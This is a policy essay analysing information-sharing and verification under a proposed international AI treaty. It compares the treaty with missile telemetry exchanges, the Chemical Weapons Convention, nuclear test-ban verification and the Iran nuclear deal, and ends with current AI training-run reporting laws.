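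Outside auditing of AI companies is still immature. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that outside evaluators lack uniform rules, have much less power than the companies and may have conflicts of interest. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares private AI auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant agency if they expected a bad rating.

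A company that chose and paid the auditor of its computation could replace a strict auditor with a friendlier one. The MIRI draft would avoid that particular conflict of interest, because the members of the Executive Council would fund the technical body and a company could not replace its inspectors.

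## Who receives the information

The members of the Executive Council would pay for the technical body and receive nearly everything it learned. Under the MIRI draft, a developer reports to its own government, the government reports to the technical body, and the technical body passes the information to the United States and China. Other governments might get summaries of test results.

| Recipient | What it would receive |
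|---|---|
| The developer's government | The plans for the run, including the code, the data and the estimated computation |
| The technical body | The report, supervised access to the data, and copies of the model on request |
| The United States and China | All the information that the technical body receives or generates |
| States invited to Council discussions | Sensitive information relevant to the discussion |
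| Other member states | Possibly a list of the tests and a summary of the results |
| The public | Details, if the Director-General thinks releasing them may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction |

### Everything, or only a summary

Article X gives the United States and China special access to information. The technical body must give both governments declarations, monitoring data, inspection results, chip registers and anything else relevant to compliance, without filtering or withholding any of it. Scher and colleagues believe both governments will want to have their own analysts check compliance.

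Article XIII has a different rule for model tests. The body may give member states' officials a summary of the results, but no state gets access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. The article makes no exception for the United States and China.

If the technical body asked for the finished Canadian hospital model and tested it, China could demand the full results under Article X, and perhaps the 58-gigabyte file of parameters, since the body had received it. Article XIII would guarantee China neither. The articles are compatible if the two powers get the full results, other states get summaries, and nobody gets the model without the company's consent. The drafters probably intended this, but a government that wanted the model could still cite Article X, so the treaty should explicitly exclude models from that article.

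The company's data are safer if the technical body never takes a copy. Material that its staff only read at the training facility is arguably not information the body has "received". But the staff would take notes, and if those notes explained how the company mixed hospital letters with ordinary text, and in what order, both governments would learn a useful part of its training method.

### What the safeguards protect

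Supervised access, access logs and the ban on removing storage devices work best for large files, because nobody can memorise 580 billion tokens or the parameters of a model. An inspector could easily remember, though, that a developer doubled the share of computer code in the last tenth of training. The logs might help investigators find the source of a leak, but they wouldn't stop somebody from using an idea at home.

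The whitelist limits this risk somewhat. Developers need to know which methods they may use, so the approved methods would be hard to keep secret. The valuable secrets would mostly be the exact settings and the choice of data. American and Chinese inspectors would see both while deciding whether to approve a run, even if the technical body kept no copy. A treaty could bar inspectors from working on AI training for several years afterwards, although a government could still question them in private.

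The International Atomic Energy Agency has handled similar conflicts. Scher and colleagues quote its standard agreement, which requires "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and note that staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. Governments have given the agency intelligence, including satellite images and documents about undeclared nuclear work in Iran. The agency also publishes detailed reports despite its duty of secrecy.

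Nuclear inspectors can do much of their work by measuring material, without learning how to build a bomb, but AI inspectors would have to read training code, which is close to a set of instructions for building the model. The MIRI draft also imposes a duty of secrecy while requiring that two governments receive everything, so the duty would mainly protect companies from everyone except those governments.

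### A collection worth stealing

The technical body would gather the most useful training methods in one place. Its files could include code from hundreds of runs, rejected applications, reports of accidental discoveries, and its own measurements of which methods save the most computation. Researchers elsewhere would have to repeat many experiments to learn as much.

If new code and data were nine times as efficient as the old, as in the hypothetical retraining experiment, a secret project that stole them would need only about 110 H100s to do work that would otherwise take 1,000. A cluster that small would be much harder to find. The draft requires "robust security practices" but does not specify them. The body could reduce the risk of theft by leaving code at developers' sites and giving staff who test models access only to the models.

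Every member state would also send a representative to the Research Controls division, which receives reports of accidental discoveries. This would give smaller states a role, but it could let officials from many countries see the discoveries the treaty is most meant to contain. Representatives could help define restricted research without seeing every report.

Article X also causes problems for whistleblowers and intelligence sharing. The technical body must protect a whistleblower's identity but also give China all the information it receives. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden cluster that only a dozen people knew about, the details could identify the engineer even without a name. Intelligence agencies usually share secrets on condition that the recipient gets permission before passing them on. Scher and colleagues cite this practice as a model for confidentiality, but the body could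 not follow it while required to share everything with China. Agencies would probably withhold their best evidence. The treaty should allow the body to protect its sources from a government under suspicion.

### Missile telemetry

The United States and the Soviet Union shared sensitive missile test data under the START treaty of 1991. During a test flight, instruments on a long-range missile measured its acceleration, its temperatures and when its stages separated, and broadcast these readings, called telemetry. *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), by the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation at the US State Department, explains that telemetry helped each side check limits such as throw-weight, roughly the load a missile can deliver.

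According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a state that tested a missile had to give the other side recordings of all the telemetry broadcast during each flight, originally within 50 days, and let it acquire equipment to play them. The testing state also had to explain the format of the data, except for data from the re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads. But it had to name the measurements and explain how to convert them into physical values only where the other side needed them to work out acceleration, stage separation and the release of re-entry vehicles. The other side could therefore receive many readings without being told what they measured.

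Each state could encrypt some data from a missile's front section on up to two test flights a year of one existing type, and on flights of former or retired types. It could never encrypt data on how the stages worked. Under the rules in the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, the recipient could show the recordings to officials who needed them for the treaty but could not publish them without agreement.

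Missile telemetry is a good precedent for sharing test results but a weaker one for sharing training code, because knowing how fast a missile accelerated does not tell a government how to build it. A closer equivalent for AI would be the total computation, power records, a list of the approved methods used and the results of agreed tests. Both governments could receive these while the code stayed at the training site. They would learn less about why models were improving, but the technical body could investigate that on site and share only its conclusions.

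The exchange shrank under the next treaty, New START. During the negotiations, Russia argued that it should no longer have to share telemetry because it was building new missiles and the United States wasn't, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. New START's limits did not depend on telemetry, so the two sides agreed to exchange data from an equal number of launches, at most five a year. The testing state chose which launches to share. For 2012, each side shared data from one launch, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The *New START Annex on Telemetry* let each state hide the telemetry from launches it did not intend to share.

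Russia stopped sharing information altogether when it suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the United States followed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty has since expired. AI negotiators would recognize Russia's objection, because equal sharing rules reveal more about the country that is developing more new technology.

### Why a leading state might refuse

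In *Proving the Negative* (August 2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries could make training runs as large as they liked, but they would have to declare every run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring. Companies and cloud providers would keep records that are hard to alter secretly. A joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if it suspected a violation.

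Each government would learn what the other was about to build. Daley thinks this could appeal to both if they expect AI development to continue, if neither thinks a short lead would become permanent, and if the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. But a government that is ahead and expects a lasting, decisive advantage has little reason to warn its rival.

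Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and the declarations give China two months' notice of each large American run. If China would catch up anyway, the notice does the United States little harm, and the United States gets the same notice of Chinese runs. If six months were enough to build a system that nobody could match, the United States could lose its advantage by giving away two of those months. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally strong and vulnerable. Two states that both hope for a monopoly might have no such basis for agreement.

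MIRI's treaty reduces this problem by banning the runs most likely to create a decisive lead, though the leader must first agree to the ban. It would also produce code, data and test results from medium-sized runs, whereas Daley's agreement would produce narrow records of the largest ones. A rival would learn more about how to train an efficient model from MIRI's reports, but more about the scale of the leader's biggest projects from Daley's records.

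### More assurance, fewer secrets

Even governments that want mutual warning may disagree about how much to reveal. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access needed to check an agreement can expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where legal and illegal work happen in the same place.

Vaynman and Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector may learn commercial secrets by checking it. Daley places AI data centres between these cases. They are large and use a lot of electricity, but the same chips can serve customers, corporate research and the military. Someone checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can assemble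 computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

MIRI's chip register would help inspectors find data centres, but it would also help a military plan attacks on them. Article XII of the draft treaty permits military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort against a state that seems to be building superintelligence. The drafters want chips in fewer places partly because that would make the chips easier to disable.

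Removing sensitive details from the records may not be enough to protect secrets. Daley points out that even totals can reveal the timing of a company's experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns can reveal how reliable a country's chips are. A rival could combine such records with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, and could store them until it had better AI to analyse them. A government that fears this will provide less data, which leaves its rival less certain that the government is complying. The rival then asks for more access, which gives the first government more to fear.

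The 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban show how politicians deal with the remaining uncertainty. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted on-site inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

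Suppose five of 100 unexplained tremors in a year were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have about a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have about a 31% chance. Better seismographs would help inspectors choose more promising sites, but governments would still have to decide how much chance of cheating to accept. Daley makes the same point about the real dispute, in which three and seven were both political judgements. Governments could bargain in a similar way over MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year.

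Daley also cites Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows how opponents of an agreement can use real technical doubts against it. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody was sure how practical this was. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters emphasised the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Opponents of an AI treaty could argue in the same way about training spread across many small sites. Demands for greater certainty would then lead to more intrusive inspections, which would increase the fear of spying.

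An agreement could plausibly fail in the way Daley describes, but it doesn't have to. The United States and Russia exchanged telemetry from nearly all their long-range missile tests under START, which was in force until 2009. They had agreed on which facts each side needed and which it could keep secret. Daley wants something similar for AI, which he calls "filterability". The inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, rather than trust them. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a determined government.

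He also recommends testing ways to cheat before negotiations become fixed. The two sides would agree on the assumptions, disclose who paid for the work, repeat it independently and publish the uncertainty in the results. A trusted panel could keep the most dangerous details secret. Scientists spent two decades testing ideas for the later comprehensive nuclear test ban, and an AI treaty would need much faster results.

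Article X makes filtering harder because it bars the technical body from withholding information from the two powers, so any filtering would have to happen before the body received it. For example, a secure computer at the training site could check the code against the whitelist and report only whether the code passed. This would protect the developer's methods, provided both governments trusted the computer, but it would give the body less evidence about algorithmic progress.

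### Why rivals may still want to share

Scher and colleagues argue that early exchanges between the United States and China could keep either side from mistaking rapid AI progress for preparation for an attack. The risk is considerable when a government can see large data centres but not what happens inside them. At the speed the drafters assume, a site with 100,000 H100s could reach their ban threshold in less than three hours. A rival that saw such a site on satellite images might start a crash programme of its own. It would have less reason to do so if inspectors confirmed that the chips were only being used to serve customers.

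Shared test results could also correct rumours. Suppose Chinese officials heard that an American company had found a way to cut the computation needed to train models by 90%. The technical body might test the method on medium-sized runs and find that it saved only a third. It could tell both governments at once, before China began a secret project in response and American intelligence noticed it.

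Sharing a warning is less reassuring when the warning is true. If the method did save nine-tenths of the computation, each government would know that the other had learned this too, and might fear that the other would use it first. Sharing would still help if they could respond together, for instance by lowering a threshold or pausing the runs that used the method. Without an agreed response, sharing the warning might start the race it was supposed to prevent.

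The case for sharing test results and measures of total computation is strong because they let governments judge a danger without copying the method. The case for sharing training code is much weaker. Sharing also has to happen early. Daley warns that if a system detects a violation only after somebody has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

### States outside the Council

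Canada would have to obey the same thresholds as the United States and China but would see much less of the evidence. If the technical body cut the ban threshold to 10^23 FLOP, Canadian companies would have to comply, but the Canadian government might get only a summary of the tests behind the decision. If Canada raised a dispute, the Council would provide "appropriate" information in its possession and would itself decide what was appropriate.

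The imbalance would also affect business. American and Chinese inspectors would read the hospital company's code, but Canadian officials would have no right to read the code of the company's American or Chinese competitors. Canada might learn more informally from the United States, a close intelligence partner, but many other countries could not count on such help.

Smaller states might worry most about cooperation between the United States and China. The draft does not require anyone to announce an exception that lets an American or Chinese training run exceed the ban threshold. Other states might suspect that the Council members were keeping the most advanced AI for themselves, and they would have no way to check.

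Governments outside the Council would have to accept the use of force on limited evidence. Under Article XII, a state that attacks an AI project must publish the attack's purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. Other members agree not to retaliate if the attack meets the treaty's requirements. But the attacking state does not have to publish the intelligence behind its decision, so a government outside the Council might be unable to judge whether the attack was necessary.

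The position would be even more awkward for Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The drafters expect Taiwan to follow the treaty through a separate arrangement, as it does with nuclear inspections, instead of joining as a party. The technical body would monitor Taiwan's factories, and Article X would require it to give China all the compliance information it collected. Taiwan could reasonably demand limits on that information before letting inspectors in.

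The Council can already invite other states to its discussions and give them sensitive information. A treaty could turn this into a right by letting a rotating group of experts from other countries examine the evidence for every threshold change and exception. The experts could keep the methods secret but publish whether they agreed with each decision. Some experts might leak what they saw, but smaller states would have a better reason to trust rules they cannot veto.

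The technical body could also publish regular aggregate figures on declared runs, refusals, exceptions and growth in training efficiency. If Canada had only one declared run in a period, its national total would describe a single company's project, so the body should combine figures from countries with few runs. The draft's test for releasing details is too narrow to cover ordinary problems. If the hospital model mistranslated medicine doses, patients and doctors would need to know, even though the fault would have nothing to do with human extinction. The Director-General should be able to publish such findings too.

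## What earlier reporting regimes delivered

The MIRI design is untested, but governments have long sorted other dangerous activities into banned, monitored and unrestricted tiers. They have done this with toxic chemicals, nuclear tests and enriched uranium. Since 2023, some have also required reports on large AI training runs.

### Chemicals sorted by danger and quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. It bans chemical weapons but has to leave most of industry alone, because many ingredients of nerve agents also go into pesticides, plastics and ink. The treaty therefore sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The *Annex on Chemicals*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, gives the criteria. Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin, and their close relatives, which have little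 or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry doesn't make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, have served as weapons or could do so, but factories may make them in bulk.

The treaty text published by the OPCW gives separate limits by weight for each list. The amounts below are for one site or plant in one year.

| Chemicals | States must declare above | Routine inspection above |
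|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | 100 g, or any amount for work on protection against chemical weapons | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

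A state may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. It must make most of them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres and the production lines may not run continuously. The limit on vessel size works like MIRI's sixteen-chip rule, since small equipment makes it slow to produce a dangerous amount.

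An AI treaty could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's separate thresholds for declarations and inspections. For most listed chemicals, the inspection threshold is several times the declaration threshold. A factory that uses five tonnes of a Schedule 2 ingredient files a declaration every year but gets no routine visits. The MIRI draft has only one tier of monitoring, so a run of 10^22 FLOP needs the same full report and two signatures as a run of 9 × 10^23. Requiring only a short form from 10^22 FLOP and adding inspectors from 10^23 would spare smaller developers much of the delay.

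The convention also counts a factory's production over the whole year, so the factory gains nothing by working in small batches. Counting each model's training compute over a year would likewise close much of the gap that MIRI's draft leaves for successive runs.

### What the chemical inspectors learn

For Schedule 2 chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states report each site's production last year, its plans for next year, its capacity and the purpose of each chemical. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out how inspectors check these figures. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice, stay for up to 96 hours, and look at records and take samples to see whether the plant has made any listed chemical that it didn't declare. They can inspect a site at most twice a year and must choose unpredictable dates.

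Checks on Schedule 3 sites are much lighter. Producers report amounts only in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, which protects commercial secrets. Inspectors pick sites at random, give five days' notice and stay for a day. Each year, a country's Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites can together receive at most three visits plus 5% of the number of sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 eligible sites would get at most eight visits a year, so a typical site could expect one about every twelve years.

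So at the bottom tier the inspectors mostly know what states have told them, though states have told them a good deal. By the end of 2023, states had declared 2,236 listed chemicals, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC). Any member state can also ask for the names and addresses of declared sites and which listed chemicals they handle. Under MIRI's treaty, Canada would have no such right to information about American or Chinese training runs.

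### Weapons that were on no list

In March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Six months earlier, the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's entire declared stockpile. Novichoks were not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, although a Russian chemist had revealed the programme in the early 1990s.

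Using a Novichok was illegal even when the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not list it. The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so it covers any toxic chemical made or kept to harm people, and its annex states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. But declarations and routine inspections follow the schedules. A laboratory that made a few kilograms of an unlisted Novichok had no duty to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical, and an inspector sampling for listed chemicals would not have been looking for it.

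States first amended the lists in 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the Salisbury attack. Governments may have had an understandable reason for waiting so long before the attack, since poisoners can also use a public list to learn which molecules to look up.

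MIRI's technique whitelist reverses the convention's approach, because above 10^22 FLOP a method is forbidden until the technical body approves it. An unlisted training method, the equivalent of Novichok, would therefore stand out in a declared run. Below that size, the treaty would have the same gap as the schedules. A small model that could help someone design a virus would cross neither threshold, even if the research behind it were illegal. Drafters could borrow the convention's other safeguard and prohibit training a model of any size for certain purposes. Purpose is hard to prove, but the ban would give governments grounds to act once they had evidence.

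The Chemical Weapons Convention failed differently in Syria, which joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them up for destruction. The OPCW then spent years asking about gaps in the declaration, and in 2017 investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again. Later OPCW investigations concluded that Syrian forces had also dropped chlorine, which is not on the convention's schedules because factories make it in large quantities to purify water and for many other uses.

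Other states could have demanded a challenge inspection in Syria or anywhere else, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. The MIRI draft relies on challenge inspections to find hidden chips, so it is important to understand why governments left this power unused. A likely reason is that the accuser is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and the accused state may retaliate with a demand of its own. An AI treaty could reduce the embarrassment by having each side carry out a few routine challenge inspections every year.

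### A cap on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, describes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* how the two delegations wrote the text in Moscow in five weeks. His colleagues from the State Department wanted a low limit and those from the Defense Department wanted a higher one, so they left the choice to the summit.

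A Soviet participant recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that officials printed the treaty on its special paper with a blank space for the yield limit. The Soviet nuclear and defence ministries had wanted something like a quota, with one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. Nixon and Brezhnev instead settled fairly quickly on a single limit of 150 kilotons. This was a real restriction, since from 1972 to 1976 the Soviet Union conducted at least 24 tests reportedly above that limit, and the United States at least 13.

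Negotiators also had to decide what to do about peaceful explosions, which the Soviet Union used to put out oil-well fires and hoped to use for digging canals. Designers can also learn about weapons from a device that digs a canal, so Ifft and his counterparts stopped trying to judge intent and classified explosions by location. An explosion at a declared weapons site counted as a weapons test, and an explosion anywhere else counted as peaceful and came under a second treaty, signed in 1976. The same 150-kiloton limit applied to both. Several peaceful devices could go off together with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons if each stayed within 150 kilotons and the other side could check this.

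MIRI's exceptions for medicine and vehicles raise the same question of intent. The test ban suggests a blunt solution, which is to apply one limit to everybody. The rule for group explosions could also help with searches in which a developer trains hundreds of trial models. A treaty could set one limit for each model and a higher one for the whole group.

### The dispute over Soviet yields

A country that monitors nuclear tests from abroad has to detect a tremor, identify it as an explosion and estimate its size. At 150 kilotons the first two steps were easy, according to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, but the third was "remarkably contentious". Seismologists estimate the yield from the strength of the tremor with a formula of this kind:

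m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

Here m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that depend partly on the rock. The hard rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbed less of the blast than the softer rock in Nevada, so the same bomb produced a stronger distant signal in Kazakhstan, and the correct value of a was higher there.

A small error in a causes a large error in the estimated yield, Y. If, for illustration, b is 0.8 and an analyst uses a value of a that is 0.2 too low, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.2 ÷ 0.8), or about 1.8. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then appear to be an illegal test of 267 kilotons.

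President Reagan told Congress in 1985 that the Soviet Union had "likely violated" the treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and he repeated the finding in 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987). His own directive, the White House's *NSDD 202*, was more careful and described the military harm only "if" the tests had been substantially above 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that analysts had not properly accounted for the geology and that their accusations of cheating rested on inflated yield estimates. British seismologists had been getting lower estimates because they corrected for the rock more effectively. Ifft writes that experts eventually accepted the British estimates as more accurate.

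To remedy this, the treaty required each side to give the other the true yields and locations of some earlier tests, along with data on the rock, so that both could set the constants correctly. But the exchange would begin only after ratification. In the 1976 *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Scowcroft told President Ford that a final estimate for two Soviet tests would take several weeks and that the treaties' data would help once they were in force. They did not enter into force for another fourteen years. The Senate withheld its consent partly because the yields were uncertain, and they stayed uncertain partly because this delayed the data exchange. Meanwhile, both governments promised to respect the limit without the data.

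A government that had to estimate the computation in a rival's training runs from the finished models would face much the same problem, except that the unknowns would be data and methods instead of rock. Suppose a Chinese developer trained a model with a legal 9 × 10^23 FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as American analysts assumed. The analysts would conclude from the model's test scores that the run had taken 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, far above the ban threshold. The United States and China could prepare for this before signing any agreement by exchanging the exact computation and test scores of a few old models.

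Better data would not settle every dispute over verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presented the critics' argument that seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test might sometimes be measured as 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented such uncertainties as a fatal flaw because they wanted to keep testing. The Office of Technology Assessment's more neutral *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, states that calling a treaty verifiable or unverifiable requires a judgement about its benefits and about how much risk is acceptable.

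The negotiators had foreseen some of the trouble. Even a bomb's builders cannot predict its yield exactly, so the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would be a reason for talks but not a violation. AI developers can count operations much more precisely, but a run planned at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP could still cross the ban threshold if a fault forced the company to repeat part of it. A similar allowance for AI training would need to be small, since developers control how close to the limit they plan a run.

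### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure the yield of one of its nuclear tests. Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans measured one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a second hole drilled near the bomb. As the shock wave moved upwards it crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing gave the yield. Both sides were satisfied with the results.

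New verification rules followed in 1990, and they turned a simple cap into something close to MIRI's three tiers:

| Planned yield | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 150 kilotons | Banned |
| Above 50 kilotons | The other side may also measure the explosion on site |
| Above 35 kilotons | The other side may inspect the site |
| Lower | Advance notice only |

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) explains the purpose of the lower tiers. A state that wanted to set off 300 kilotons in secret could muffle the blast in a huge underground cavity. With only a cap, it would have to make the explosion look half as large. Under the new rules, it had to cut the apparent yield almost ninefold, to about 35 kilotons, or foreign inspectors would be entitled to come and would find the cavity. Digging the cavity would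 take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

MIRI's reporting threshold would help in the same way. If a treaty had only the upper limit, a developer with a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have to hide half of it. With the lower threshold, the developer would have to either hide nearly all of it or show inspectors the code. The committee admitted that the Soviet Union might be able to evade the 35- and 50-kiloton triggers, but thought this mattered little because the triggers were mainly meant to protect the cap. Hiding medium-sized runs under MIRI's treaty would do more harm, because the technical body's staff would also need to learn from those runs.

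With better estimates of past tests, the committee could rule out any major Soviet violation since 1976. It could not tell whether the Soviet Union had always complied or had slightly exceeded the limit a few times, but it saw no clear military reason for slight violations. Ifft, writing much later, still did not know which was true. The regime had made it possible to answer the important question, whether there had been a major violation, but this took sixteen years from the signing of the treaty.

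By then testing was almost over. Soviet teams monitored two American tests under the treaty, but Americans never monitored a Soviet one because Gorbachev stopped testing in 1991. The notification duty remains in force, and in 2020 the US State Department raised concerns that Russian experiments might breach it. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) quotes those concerns in arguing that such testing should be taken seriously.

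### Iran's uranium

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran and six powers concluded in July 2015, capped uranium enrichment, which inspectors could measure much more exactly than a distant explosion. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, the lighter isotope, which can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by separating out the heavier atoms. At 3.67% uranium-235, a level suited to power stations, about 26 heavy atoms remain for each light one. At 20% there are four, and at 60% fewer than one. A bomb usually takes uranium enriched to about 90%, so most of the separation it needs is finished at levels that sound low.

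The deal set several limits at once:

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg, in the form of uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Production of key centrifuge parts | Continuous surveillance | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Monitoring from production onwards | 25 years |

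American officials said the deal was meant to provide warning time. They estimated that before the deal Iran could have produced enough uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and that the limits would extend this to about a year. The gap between MIRI's two thresholds serves a similar purpose, but the warning time it provides would shrink whenever training methods improved, while Iran's would have stayed roughly constant as long as the limits held.

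The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had cameras, electronic seals, daily access to the main plants, and instruments that continuously measured the enrichment of gas in the pipes. Its quarterly reports gave the other governments precise figures. The deal allowed Iran 130 tonnes of heavy water, which certain reactors need, and in 2016 the IAEA twice found Iran holding more. The excess was under one tonne each time, and Iran shipped heavy water abroad to correct it.

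The Iran nuclear deal failed because governments abandoned it. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them openly in July 2019, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. The IAEA's reports kept the other powers informed of each step but didn't give them a way to stop it.

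In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the nuclear deal's extra monitoring. For a time it let the cameras run but kept the recordings, promising to hand them over if the other side lifted sanctions. In June 2022 it had the cameras removed. The IAEA later said it had lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning an unbroken record, about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, certain centrifuge parts, heavy water and ore concentrate. Inspectors can trust their last count as long as cameras and seals stay in place. After a gap they have to count again, and they cannot know what was removed in the meantime.

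The IAEA could still inspect the enriched uranium under Iran's older obligations, and it did so until Israel, followed by the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Just before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure if enriched further. By November 2025 the agency had reported losing continuity of knowledge about this material too.

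A gap in monitoring would do more damage under an AI treaty than under a nuclear one. If the cameras in a data centre were off for a month, inspectors could afterwards count the chips and check their serial numbers, but they could not tell how many training runs had taken place. Uranium leaves traces that inspectors may find years later, and it is dangerous only where it is physically present, whereas someone can carry a finished model out on a memory stick. The Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute about access to a suspicious site. At the speed that MIRI's drafters assume, 1,000 H100s could complete twice the banned amount of training in that time. A treaty could remove the benefit of disabling cameras by requiring chips to switch off automatically when monitoring stops, but the mechanism would have to withstand the owner's attempts to disable it.

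### Reporting duties in AI law

Several governments already require AI developers to file reports when a training run exceeds a set size. Scholefield and colleagues note that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than these laws.

| Law | Size of run | What developers must report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | That a model has reached or will reach this size | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
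| US executive order of 2023 | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training activities, security and results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Serious safety incidents, and large companies' assessments of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Serious safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

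These laws attach duties to the largest training runs but don't ban any run because of its size. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit every new run in the table's second column except the biological models, so the size at which regulators now start monitoring is at least ten times the size above which the treaty would ban training.

In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using 10^25 FLOP to train a model, or of learning that it will. The law then presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, though the developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk if it seems as capable. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros,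 whichever is higher.

The European rules improve on the MIRI draft in two ways. First, the Act counts the computation used for generating training data, initial training and later fine-tuning, whereas MIRI's count leaves out data generation. Second, the Commission's guidelines treat most language models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose models, whose developers must keep technical documentation that includes the amount of computation, and provide it on request. The Canadian hospital model would be exactly at that threshold. European officials could in principle use this power to study medium-sized models, but they would have to know which ones to ask about.

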